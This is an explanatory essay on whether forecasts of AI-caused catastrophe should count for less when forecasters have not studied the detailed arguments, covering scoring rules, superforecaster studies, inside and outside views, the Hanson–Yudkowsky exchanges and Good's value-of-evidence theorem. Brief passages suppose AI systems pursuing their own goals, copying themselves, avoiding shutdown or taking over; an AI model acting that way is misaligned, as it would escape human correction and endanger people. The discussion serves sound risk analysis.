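# Should forecasters count for less if they have not studied the detailed arguments?

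## What the dispute is about

People with strong forecasting records tend to give global catastrophes lower probabilities than people who study those catastrophes professionally. Critics suspect that many of the forecasters have not studied the subject in any depth. The dispute is about whether a forecast deserves less weight when the forecaster lacks engagement, meaning that they have not studied the detailed arguments well enough to state them and say where they disagree.

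The gap is widest for artificial intelligence (AI). In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. At the end of the study, the median sceptic put the probability at 0.12%, and the median member of the concerned group put it at 20%. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The members of the concerned group were domain experts.

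That is a ratio of about 167 to 1, but the researchers, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), picked the groups because they disagreed, so it shows how large the disagreement can get. In FRI's larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000. That gap is still wide, but the ratio is about eight to one. The sceptics of 2023 were also familiar with the subject by the time they gave their final numbers, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, so their 0.12% doesn't represent the views of people who have read nothing.

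### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast is someone's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an event is. For some events, forecasters can base the estimate on a count of past cases. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million, based on the record from 1970 to 2007. When an event has never happened, there are no past cases to count directly, so the estimate is a degree of belief based on the available evidence.

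Numbers of this kind are still better than words. Mellers and her co-authors recount that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean a chance higher than 30%.

The usual way to score such forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the probability that the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, subtracting 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, squaring the differences and adding them up. The average over many forecasts is the Brier score. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to rain and 30% to a dry day. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it stays dry, it is 0.98.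 (Some authors count only one of the two squares, which halves every score.)

Brier's example used ten forecasts, and rain followed three of them. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who could not tell one day from another and forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability p and reports f, their expected score is 2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²], which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. Exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call this kind of rule a proper scoring rule.

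A related measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives the example of a forecaster who gave 50% to twenty events, of which nine happened, and 25% to sixteen events, of which three happened. Those forecasts were close, but the forecaster did worse on eight events given 0%, two of which happened. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

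### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from a series of tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast geopolitical events and were ranked by Brier score. The Good Judgment Project won every year. It gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and grouped them into teams.

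Any contest produces a top 2%, even one decided by pure luck. If the superforecasters had only been lucky, their accuracy should have slid back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that for two years in a row it mostly did not. Better forecasters in the project tended to score higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and to look for evidence against their own beliefs. The strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts. Even in this project, then, knowledge and effort went along with accuracy, although the knowledge was of politics in general and not of one specialised argument.

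Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the evidence on this kind of forecasting is mostly limited to geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

A domain expert is a person with professional or research knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. The label is broad, and the XPT's experts included published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who work on existential risk in general. The two categories overlap, since several of the concerned experts of 2023 had strong public forecasting records on short-run questions.

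### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time

Waiting to see which forecasters were right cannot settle the dispute when the forecasts are about extinction by 2100. The answer would come decades too late to guide any decision, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

Survival would also be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. A person who gave catastrophe a 0.12% chance gave survival 99.88%, and a person who gave catastrophe 20% gave survival 80%. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that outcome favours the lower forecast by 99.88 to 80, or about 1.25 to 1. An observer who first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then give the lower one about a 56% chance.

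Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) add, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that the Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 1.96 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 1.996. They prefer a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −4.6 for the first forecast and −6.9 for the second. A forecaster who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens, and no later forecasts can make up for that.

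They also propose two ways to test forecasters without waiting for long-run questions to resolve. Researchers can score short-run questions that may serve as early warnings, or ask accurate forecasters to predict the median answer of another team of accurate forecasters, which gives feedback within days. The second method measures agreement rather than truth, and its inventors call it an imperfect proxy. Neither camp has done better overall on short-run questions so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

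### Three questions that people confuse

How should an analyst combine many forecasts into one number? The analyst need not hold any view on the subject. When the outcomes become known, this is a technical problem. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to people who had been more accurate or put in more effort, and less to older forecasts, and it could check each choice against results. An analyst of extinction forecasts has no results to check against.

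One question is how far a layperson should defer to forecasters, which means adopting their probabilities, wholly or partly, without checking the reasons for them. A layperson may be unable to tell which forecasters understand the arguments, so a rule that gives less weight to those who have not studied them is of little use to the layperson unless someone else can reliably identify those forecasters.

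Someone who already has evidence and a view of their own must decide what a disagreement adds to that evidence and how far to change their view. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents cannot disagree if they start from identical prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes doubts about applying this result to real disputes, where people seldom start from the same priors. Karger and colleagues recommend a compromise between asking "what do they know we don't?" and asking "what do we know they don't?"

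The answer can depend on who is judging the forecasts. An analyst might reasonably give two groups of forecasters equal weight, while a specialist who has heard the sceptics' reasons and found a mistake in them barely changes their own forecast.

### Weight, and two ways of averaging

Weight is the share that a forecast receives in a combination. Call the low forecast a, the high forecast b, and the weight on the low one w, a number from 0 to 1. Averaging the probabilities gives

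p = w·a + (1 − w)·b.

The same formula describes a listener who forecasts b and hears another person forecast a. The listener ignores the other person if w = 0 and defers completely if w = 1.

The other common method takes the weighted average of the forecasters' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

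The log-odds are about −6.72 for the 0.12% forecast and about −1.39 for the 20% forecast. With equal weights, they average −4.06, which converts to 1.7%. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 10.1%. Now suppose the analyst discounts the low forecast.

| Weight on the 0.12% forecast | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| one third | 13.4% | 4.0% |
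| one tenth | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| zero | 20% | 20% |

Cutting the low forecast's weight from a half to a third raises the combined forecast by a third under one method and more than doubles it under the other. Switching methods at equal weights changes the result nearly sixfold. The choice of method can therefore matter more than the discount, and two people who argue about how much to trust superforecasters may actually disagree about how to combine forecasts. The methods give similar results only when the discount is severe.

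Whether to average the two groups' probabilities or their log-odds depends on why the listener thinks the groups disagree. Averaging probabilities makes sense if the listener thinks one group is right but can't tell which. If estimates of 0.12% and 20% are equally likely to be right, the overall risk is 10.1%. Averaging log-odds makes sense if the listener thinks both groups are reading the same evidence with some error. The Good Judgment Project's winning method worked with log-odds, which is some evidence in their favour, but it won on geopolitical questions whose answers later became known.

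Averaging log-odds also makes the result depend heavily on the exact size of very small probabilities, and few people can say whether they mean 0.12% or 0.0012%. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the equal-weight log-odds average would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.17%, while the plain average would have stayed at about 10%.

### The main positions

Those who favour a discount hold that forecasters who do not know the main arguments have left out relevant evidence, so their forecasts should count for less. Defenders of track records reply that accuracy on scored questions is the best-tested sign of good judgement, and that familiarity with an argument cannot replace it. Some critics object that whoever decides which arguments a forecaster must study has already taken a side. Some add that people who find a danger plausible are more likely to study it, so their agreement is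 weaker evidence than it seems. Others suspect that dwelling on a detailed scenario makes it feel more probable than it is. An intermediate position applies the discount only in subjects where detailed knowledge has been shown to improve forecasts.

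## Inside view and outside view

Forecasters can reason from the particulars of a case, such as its causes, mechanisms and plans, which psychologists call the inside view. They can also take the outside view and look at how often similar cases turned out a given way. The original research on the two views mostly concerned people predicting how long their own projects would take. Many people believe research has shown the outside view to be more accurate, and some of them apply that conclusion to AI.

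### The curriculum project

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

Kahneman then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, to think of other teams that had reached the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had never finished. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought that this team's prospects were slightly worse than the others'. The team dropped the subject, carried on and finished about eight years later. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) used the story to introduce the terms "inside view" and "outside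 view".

The expert knew about the other teams all along, but his own written estimate was still somewhere between 18 and 30 months. He used that knowledge only when Kahneman asked him about it.

One project can't show that a method works. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the expert's forecast was "surely a fluke". He claimed only that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far from it.

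### The planning fallacy

The idea is older than the terms. Kahneman and Tversky separated two kinds of information in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report they published as a paper in 1979. Singular information is about the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. They thought that people rely too much on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

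They called one result of this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. It often occurs even when underestimating carries a penalty. One reason is that people who think through a plan step by step tend not to combine the risks. A builder finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong. If there are ten possible setbacks, each independent and with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

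Later experiments found the same pattern. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) describes one in which people planned their Christmas shopping. Those who first described where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

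Kahneman and Tversky did not conclude that forecasters should ignore the particulars. They proposed a way to combine both kinds of information:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one.
2. Find or estimate the spread of outcomes in that class.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the new case.
4. Estimate how well such intuitive estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation between 0 and 1.
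5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and keep only that fraction of the distance between them.

In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, a publisher's expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The expert thinks they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. It would be 4,000 if the expert's impressions had no predictive value and 12,000 if they were perfect. The weight given to the inside view therefore depends on how well inside views have worked for that kind of question. Kahneman and Tversky added that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

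They also said that it would not always be possible, because some problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, are essentially unique. Experts on such problems have only singular information. Long-term forecasters never have directly relevant past outcomes, but they can sometimes find a substitute by rephrasing the question. For instance, it may be hard to find projects comparable to a new product in cost, but easier to find projects comparable in how far they went over budget.

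They accepted that their procedure will hardly ever predict an outcome more extreme than anything in the past, an objection that matters a great deal for extinction. They replied that forecasters who try to predict exceptional outcomes will raise many false alarms. That is a good answer for someone who needs a single best guess of a book's sales. But a forecaster who gives extinction a 5% chance isn't predicting extinction, so we can't use the false-alarm argument to judge whether 5% is too high.

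Kahneman and Lovallo made a stronger claim for the outside view in their 1993 paper. They argued that it is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view if forecasters apply both with equal intelligence and skill. The economist Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quoted a review by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that reproduced this claim. Kahneman and Lovallo were writing about business decisions, and they still wanted organisations to make good use of both views.

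### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned the outside view into a planning method. Planners collect finished projects of the same type, compare the results with the original forecasts, and correct the new forecast for the usual error. In Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the first practical example is a tram line in Edinburgh.

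Jason Collins's *The outside view* reports Flyvbjerg's finding that demand forecasts for rail projects typically missed by 51%, predicting too many passengers. A planner who knows this can correct the forecast for a new line without finding the mistakes in that forecast.

Not all of these errors come from the inside view. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, objected that Kahneman and Lovallo had underrated deliberate "cooking", in which people produce rosy forecasts to get a project started. Comparing a forecast with past results counters both dishonesty and honest optimism. But because some overruns come from dishonest forecasts, a long record of overruns does not by itself prove that thinking about details misleads people.

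### What people now mean by "outside view"

People have since used the term "outside view" for much more than reference classes. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people call an outside view in hundreds of conversations, mostly among people interested in AI. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but now he wanted them to drop the term and say what they were doing.

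Suppose someone says that, on the outside view, AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. They may have a base rate in mind, meaning how often an outcome occurs within a reference class. The original research directly supports using base rates, as long as there are enough past cases and they are similar enough to the new one.

Forecasters who have not studied the detailed arguments may be deferring to a survey of experts, a market or the majority opinion instead of using base rates. Kahneman and Tversky's argument for base rates does not support such deference, and their report stressed that experts share many of the biases of laypeople. Separate evidence, including the results of the Good Judgment Project, supports combining many people's forecasts, but those people may have been using either the inside or the outside view.

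They may instead be extending a trend, such as the growth of the world economy. Researchers differ on whether this is an inside or an outside view. Kahneman and Tversky allowed forecasters to adjust a distribution for a long-term trend, but Tetlock and Mellers, in the review that Hanson quoted, counted extrapolating trends as part of the inside view. Kokotajlo found people using both labels. They tended to call it an inside view when someone also argued that this particular trend was the right one to extend.

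The speaker may instead be drawing an analogy with one or two past events. Kokotajlo treats analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be tiny and the similarities loose. The planning research gives little support to this use of analogy. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure requires forecasters to know how widely outcomes vary, and one or two cases cannot show that.

Finally, they may just think the idea sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo calls this the anti-weirdness heuristic. It might be a good rule, but it only becomes a base rate if someone counts how often strange predictions come true. In 2005 Hanson suggested collecting predictions of events that the predictor had called unprecedented and seeing what fraction of them happened, but he gave no figures.

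Even for base rates, the evidence applies imperfectly to AI. The planning studies show that people are too optimistic about finishing their own work. They don't show that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, which is not a plan of their own, will overestimate the danger. Hanson suggested that inside views might lead people to overestimate how quickly technology will change. That is plausible, since people who imagine an invention step by step may forget the delays, but it concerns timing more than danger.

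Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One reviewer of his post pointed out that people also misuse the word "truth", and nobody proposes to drop it. Another still found it useful to distinguish arguments that look at patterns from arguments that look at mechanisms, without assuming that either kind is better. That distinction seems reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat the success of base rates in planning as evidence for a hunch or an analogy just because they are all called "outside view".

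### Is AI more like a technology or a species?

Anyone who wants a base rate has to choose a reference class, and one case usually belongs to many. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this reference class problem with a new book, which a publisher could compare with other books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. A broad class has more data, but its members may have little in common with the new book. A narrow class is a closer match but may contain too few cases to show the full range of outcomes.

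The choice might change a forecast of a book's sales by a few thousand copies, but it can change a forecast of AI risk from negligible to very serious.

Suppose a forecaster treats AI as one more new technology. No technology has caused human extinction, but the forecaster still has to decide how many technologies to count. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to turn such counts into probabilities, adds one to the number of times an event has happened and divides by the number of cases plus two. With 100 technologies and no extinctions, this gives 1/102, or about 1%. With 1,000 technologies, it gives about 0.1%. The estimate therefore changes tenfold depending on what the forecaster counts as a separate technology. This record is also limited as evidence, because if a technology had caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to record it.

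Now suppose the forecaster treats AI as a more capable species arriving in a world that humans currently dominate. After humans reached Australia and the Americas, many large mammals there died out, although scientists dispute how much of this was due to humans and how much to climate. For this example, say half the species in this class died out.

A forecaster might not be sure which class is right. If they give the technology class, with its risk of 0.1%, a 90% chance of being the better guide, and the species class a 10% chance, the overall risk is

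0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%.

If the forecaster gives the species class only a 1% chance, the overall risk falls to about 0.6%. Nearly all of the risk in the first calculation comes from the species class, so even if they were certain that ordinary technologies never cause extinction, the overall risk would only fall from 5.1% to 5.0%.

So the forecast depends mostly on how seriously to take the comparison with a species, and counting past cases can't settle that. The forecaster has to ask whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, whether they will need resources that humans also need, and whether people will be able to stop them. The comparison is also open to doubt because people design AI systems and choose which ones to use, whereas mammoths had no influence on what human hunters were like. A forecaster has to study these particulars to choose a reference class responsibly.

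Kokotajlo uses the choice between comparing AI to a technology and comparing it to a new intelligent species as an example of analogy, not reference class forecasting. There are more past cases of new technologies than of new intelligent species, but those technologies are a good reference class only if AI resembles them in the ways that matter for extinction.

### Can a broad class keep a forecaster honest?

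Defenders of the outside view can accept all of this and still prefer broad classes. An inside view of AI may involve a long chain of reasoning, and the forecaster can bias the answer at every step without noticing. Someone who starts with a broad class like "new technologies" has fewer choices to make.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2010 post, Hanson described the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views tend to rely on surface features that are widely known to be useful, while inside views rely on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He had argued in 2005 that inside views are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". He also pointed out that simple statistical models often beat sophisticated human intuition, even though nobody thinks the world is as simple as those models.

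Hanson's 2005 remarks answered Yudkowsky's objection, in the same *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* exchange (Yudkowsky 2005), that the forecaster still chooses the reference class. Yudkowsky thought the outside view had worked for the curriculum project because the class was obvious. If the class isn't obvious, and the forecaster already has a question and perhaps an answer in mind, that answer will affect which class seems relevant. He asked why Hanson had picked predictions of unprecedented events rather than, say, predictions about technology or predictions by people whose names end in N.

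Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about AI. A broad reference class limits what forecasters can do after they choose it, but they are still free to choose which one to use. Rail planners can avoid this problem by agreeing on a class before they look at its results. Nobody did that for AI, and everyone already knows that "new technologies" will give a low risk and "more capable species" a high one.

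Hanson's concern is still a good reason to be strict with people who say a case is exceptional. If someone thinks AI doesn't belong with other technologies, they should name the feature that sets it apart and explain why that feature would make extinction more likely. Forecasters can also report results for several reference classes, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

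### The exchanges between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky gave the first clear statement of both sides on AI. They began their debate on a mailing list in October 2005, continued it on a shared blog in 2008, and debated in person in 2011. A later book collects much of the debate.

In 2005 Yudkowsky argued that no past situations were similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when it would arrive. He thought anyone who tried to put a number on the timing, even with an inside view, was bound to fail.

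Hanson thought history offered more help. In June 2008 he pointed to a few large changes in growth rates. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. Industrial economies at first doubled every 58 years and now double about every 15. He took an outside view and still forecast a drastic change, projecting that the next such shift would bring a doubling time of one to two weeks.

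Yudkowsky answered with a parable, *The Outside View's Domain*. In it, Plato reasons that life and death are opposites like waking and sleeping, so the living must come from the dead just as people wake from sleep. The similarity is real but doesn't help predict what happens to people who die.

By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling the wider problem "reference class tennis". Each side in the debate about AI had a reference class that supported what it already expected. A commenter on the website LessWrong had grouped belief in a coming AI transformation with beliefs in the arrival of a new world, and said these had been right 0% of the time. Hanson's class was changes in economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence.

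His main complaint was that people used the phrase "outside view" to end the conversation. He agreed that it can make sense to stop looking for arguments. If a student has finished every recent essay a day before the deadline, it is reasonable to predict the same for the next one and ignore the student's explanation of why this time will be different. He compared this to drawing one more ball from a barrel after seeing many others drawn. But he thought there was no such barrel of past cases for self-improving AI. In his view, experiments showing that students are bad at predicting when they will finish their essays don't come close to justifying the claim that people should stop listening to arguments about AI.

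Hanson thought this was unfair. He replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that he mainly objected to the concepts they relied on. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end the conversation, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post. Hanson suggested that they compare the concepts they each used, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", and look at how well people had done with those concepts in the past.

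Yudkowsky was right that the planning experiments don't justify ignoring arguments about AI. But they don't show that his own reasoning was reliable either, and he described the predictions he hoped to get from it as weak and vague. Hanson's question about the track record of Yudkowsky's concepts was fair, and pointing out the faults of reference classes doesn't answer it.

### Engagement and the inside view are different things

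A person can know the arguments for an AI catastrophe in detail and still decide that a base rate is the better guide. Hanson had studied the arguments closely and could say where he disagreed, but he preferred to forecast from broad historical patterns. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study also knew the subject well by the end and still gave low forecasts.

A forecaster can also take an inside view without having engaged with the detailed arguments. Someone who reads a single vivid story about an AI takeover and then gives it a 30% chance is taking an inside view, since the forecast comes from the details of the scenario. But they may never have heard the main objections to it.

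The forecast may not show the difference. Two people might both say 0.1% and mention the record of past technologies, but one has considered the comparison with a new species and can explain why it fails, while the other has never come across it. To tell them apart, a listener has to ask why they chose that reference class and what would make them change it. Giving less weight to everyone who forecasts from base rates would discount Hanson along with people who know nothing about the subject, while the reader of the takeover story would keep full weight.

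## The argument for discounting forecasters who have not studied the case

Critics suspect that many superforecasters, unlike Hanson, have never studied the arguments for an AI catastrophe. Their case for discounting those forecasters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The detailed arguments about an outcome contain evidence about whether it will happen.
2. Some forecasters do not have that evidence.
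3. A forecaster who lacks relevant evidence is less reliable on that question than they would be with it.
4. So their forecast deserves less weight than the forecast of someone who has the evidence.

The argument works well in simple cases. If two surgeons estimate a patient's chance of surviving an operation and only one has seen the scan, most people would listen to that one. Everybody agrees that a scan is evidence, and it is easy to find out who has looked at it. But people disagree about whether the arguments about AI are evidence, and it is harder to find out who has studied them.

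### Do the arguments contain evidence?

A scan gives the surgeon a new fact. Some arguments about AI also rely on facts a forecaster may not know, such as the results of experiments on existing systems. Others only draw conclusions from things the forecaster already accepts. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from the second kind, because they would already have worked out every consequence of what they knew. Real forecasters haven't, so an argument can reasonably change their minds without giving them new facts. For example, a chess player who can see the whole board may still learn something when a friend points out a forced checkmate.

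How far a persuasive argument should move a forecaster depends on how easily people can make a convincing case for something false. Suppose that advocates would produce a persuasive argument for an AI catastrophe 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming, and 60% of the time if it were not. Hearing such an argument multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a forecaster who started at 4% should move to about 5.9%. If advocates were equally likely to produce one in both cases, the forecaster shouldn't move at all. Philosophers often encounter arguments that have plausible premises but that most of their colleagues reject, which is some reason to keep the multiplier small.

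The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study took a similar line. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, a summary of that study, reports that they typically found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but would change their views if someone showed that real systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. It is hard to judge the strength of an argument one has never heard. So although it is reasonable to think that theoretical arguments are weak evidence, this doesn't excuse forecasters who have not studied the case, unless they have good grounds to distrust every argument of that kind.

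### Which forecasters have not heard them?

The support for the second premise is mostly anecdotal. A former employee of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, had many conversations about AI with superforecasters and other professional forecasters. The former employee said that many of them knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI might transform the world or threaten human survival, and had no interest in grappling with them. When someone objected that these forecasters might just disagree, the former employee replied that people who disagree understand the argument and have reasons against it, and that these forecasters did not.

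The account doesn't include the number of conversations, and the forecasters weren't a random sample. The former employee also found the arguments convincing, which may have affected which forecasters seemed to understand them. Another professional forecaster guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI questions on Metaculus had done as much work as reading one long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The suggested reason was that the site rewards shallow forecasts on many questions. That is plausible, but the 20% is still a guess, and it is about the site's users in general, most of whom are not superforecasters.

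Some superforecasters have studied the subject. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the XPT, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He had the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with in the tournament, although he met only some of the experts.

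So the second premise is probably true of some superforecasters and false of others. An analyst who discounted all superforecasters and gave every expert full weight would discount McCluskey, possibly in favor of experts who knew less than he did.

### Total evidence and Good's theorem

The requirement of total evidence is a philosophical rule that goes back to Rudolf Carnap. Schurz writes in *The requirement of total evidence* that people should "conditionalize" their degrees of belief on their total evidence, which means setting each probability in light of everything they know. The rule only covers evidence a person already has, so forecasters who have never come across an argument don't break it by leaving that argument out. They would break it if they had read the argument and left it out because it was awkward.

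The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson asked in 1931 why anyone should gather more evidence. She used an example about a playing card, which Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, or about 23%. An observer then notices a mark on the back and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the chance is now 20%. Both figures are correct given the information behind them, but most people would rather base a bet on the second.

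The philosopher A. J. Ayer pressed the same puzzle in 1957, and the statistician I. J. Good answered it ten years later with a short proof. Good considered a person who must choose one of several actions and can first make a free observation. Let V(j, k) be the expected utility of action j if the observation gives result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. A person who chooses without looking has to pick one action for all the possible results, and the best they can do is

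max over j of [ V(j, 1) + V(j, 2) + … ].

A person who looks first can pick a different action for each result, and expects

[ max over j of V(j, 1) ] + [ max over j of V(j, 2) ] + …

The second total can never be smaller than the first, because for each result the best action does at least as well as the action the first person picked in advance. The totals are equal only if a single action would be best whatever the observation showed.

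Good's proof is about getting new evidence, while Carnap's rule is about using the evidence one already has. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and one that takes almost no effort. Torsell shows that several people had reached versions of Good's result before he did, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, L. J. Savage in 1954 and Hosiasson.

### An argument with a 20% chance of being sound

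Suppose there is an argument for an AI catastrophe that a forecaster has not read. It has a 20% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and if not, the risk is 0.1%. A forecaster who knows this much but hasn't read the argument should say

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 4.08%,

or about 4.1%.

Now suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a precaution that fully prevents it costs 5. The non-reader expects to lose 4.08 units without the precaution, so they don't buy it. A reader who can tell whether the argument is sound buys the precaution if it is, and otherwise accepts an expected loss of 0.1 units. Before reading, their expected cost is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08 units, so reading the argument is worth 3 units. If the precaution cost 25 units, reading would be worth nothing, because neither person would buy it whether or not the argument was sound.

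Few people know for certain whether an argument about AI is sound after reading it. Suppose instead that reading has a 20% chance of raising the forecaster's confidence in the argument to 60%, and an 80% chance of lowering it to 10%. Their forecast becomes 12% or 2.1%, and the expected loss is about 2.7 units. Reading now reduces the expected loss by about 1.4 units, less than half as much as before. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Good's result holds for uncertain learning of this kind.

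Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that the theorem holds only under certain conditions. One is that looking must not affect how well the available actions turn out. For example, someone who investigates whether their friends are planning a surprise party may spoil it by finding out. That is seldom a problem for a forecaster reading about AI, but the time required is. A forecaster with 59 questions to answer, as in the XPT, might sensibly decide not to give one of them the 80 hours that the median sceptic spent in FRI's 2023 study. Their forecast on that question would still be less informative than it could have been.

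Good also assumed that people respond correctly to what they learn. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, a law review article, argues that any decision has an optimum amount of knowledge, and that having more can be as harmful as having less. A juror who hears only the prosecution, and forgets that the defence has yet to speak, may judge worse than someone who has heard nothing. A forecaster who reads only the case for catastrophe could make the same mistake. The third premise holds only if the forecaster also studies the objections, or at least allows for not having done so.

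### When ignorance makes a forecast too low

The non-reader's 4.1% is well calibrated. It is less informative than a reader's forecast because it is the same whether or not the argument is sound.

A forecaster who has not read the argument should expect reading it to leave their forecast unchanged on average. Their forecast has a 20% chance of rising to 20% and an 80% chance of falling to 0.1%, so reading is four times as likely to lower it as to raise it. If a critic can predict that reading the argument will raise forecasts, the forecasters must have been giving it too little credit beforehand.

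The critic's complaint is most clearly justified against a forecaster who says 0.1%, because that forecast is right only if the argument has no chance of being sound. The forecaster may have ignored the argument on purpose or never heard of it. Even in the second case, they could have allowed for arguments they didn't know about, for example by checking how often new considerations had changed their forecasts on unfamiliar subjects.

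The expected scores show the penalty for each mistake. A lower Brier score is better, as is a logarithmic score closer to zero.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the argument and can tell if it is sound | 20% or 0.1% | 0.066 | −0.11 |
| Has not read it but allows for it | 4.1% | 0.078 | −0.17 |
| Has not read it and ignores it | 0.1% | 0.081 | −0.28 |

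Ignoring the argument worsens a forecaster's Brier score only slightly more than not having read it does. The difference is much larger under the logarithmic score, which penalizes very low probabilities more heavily.

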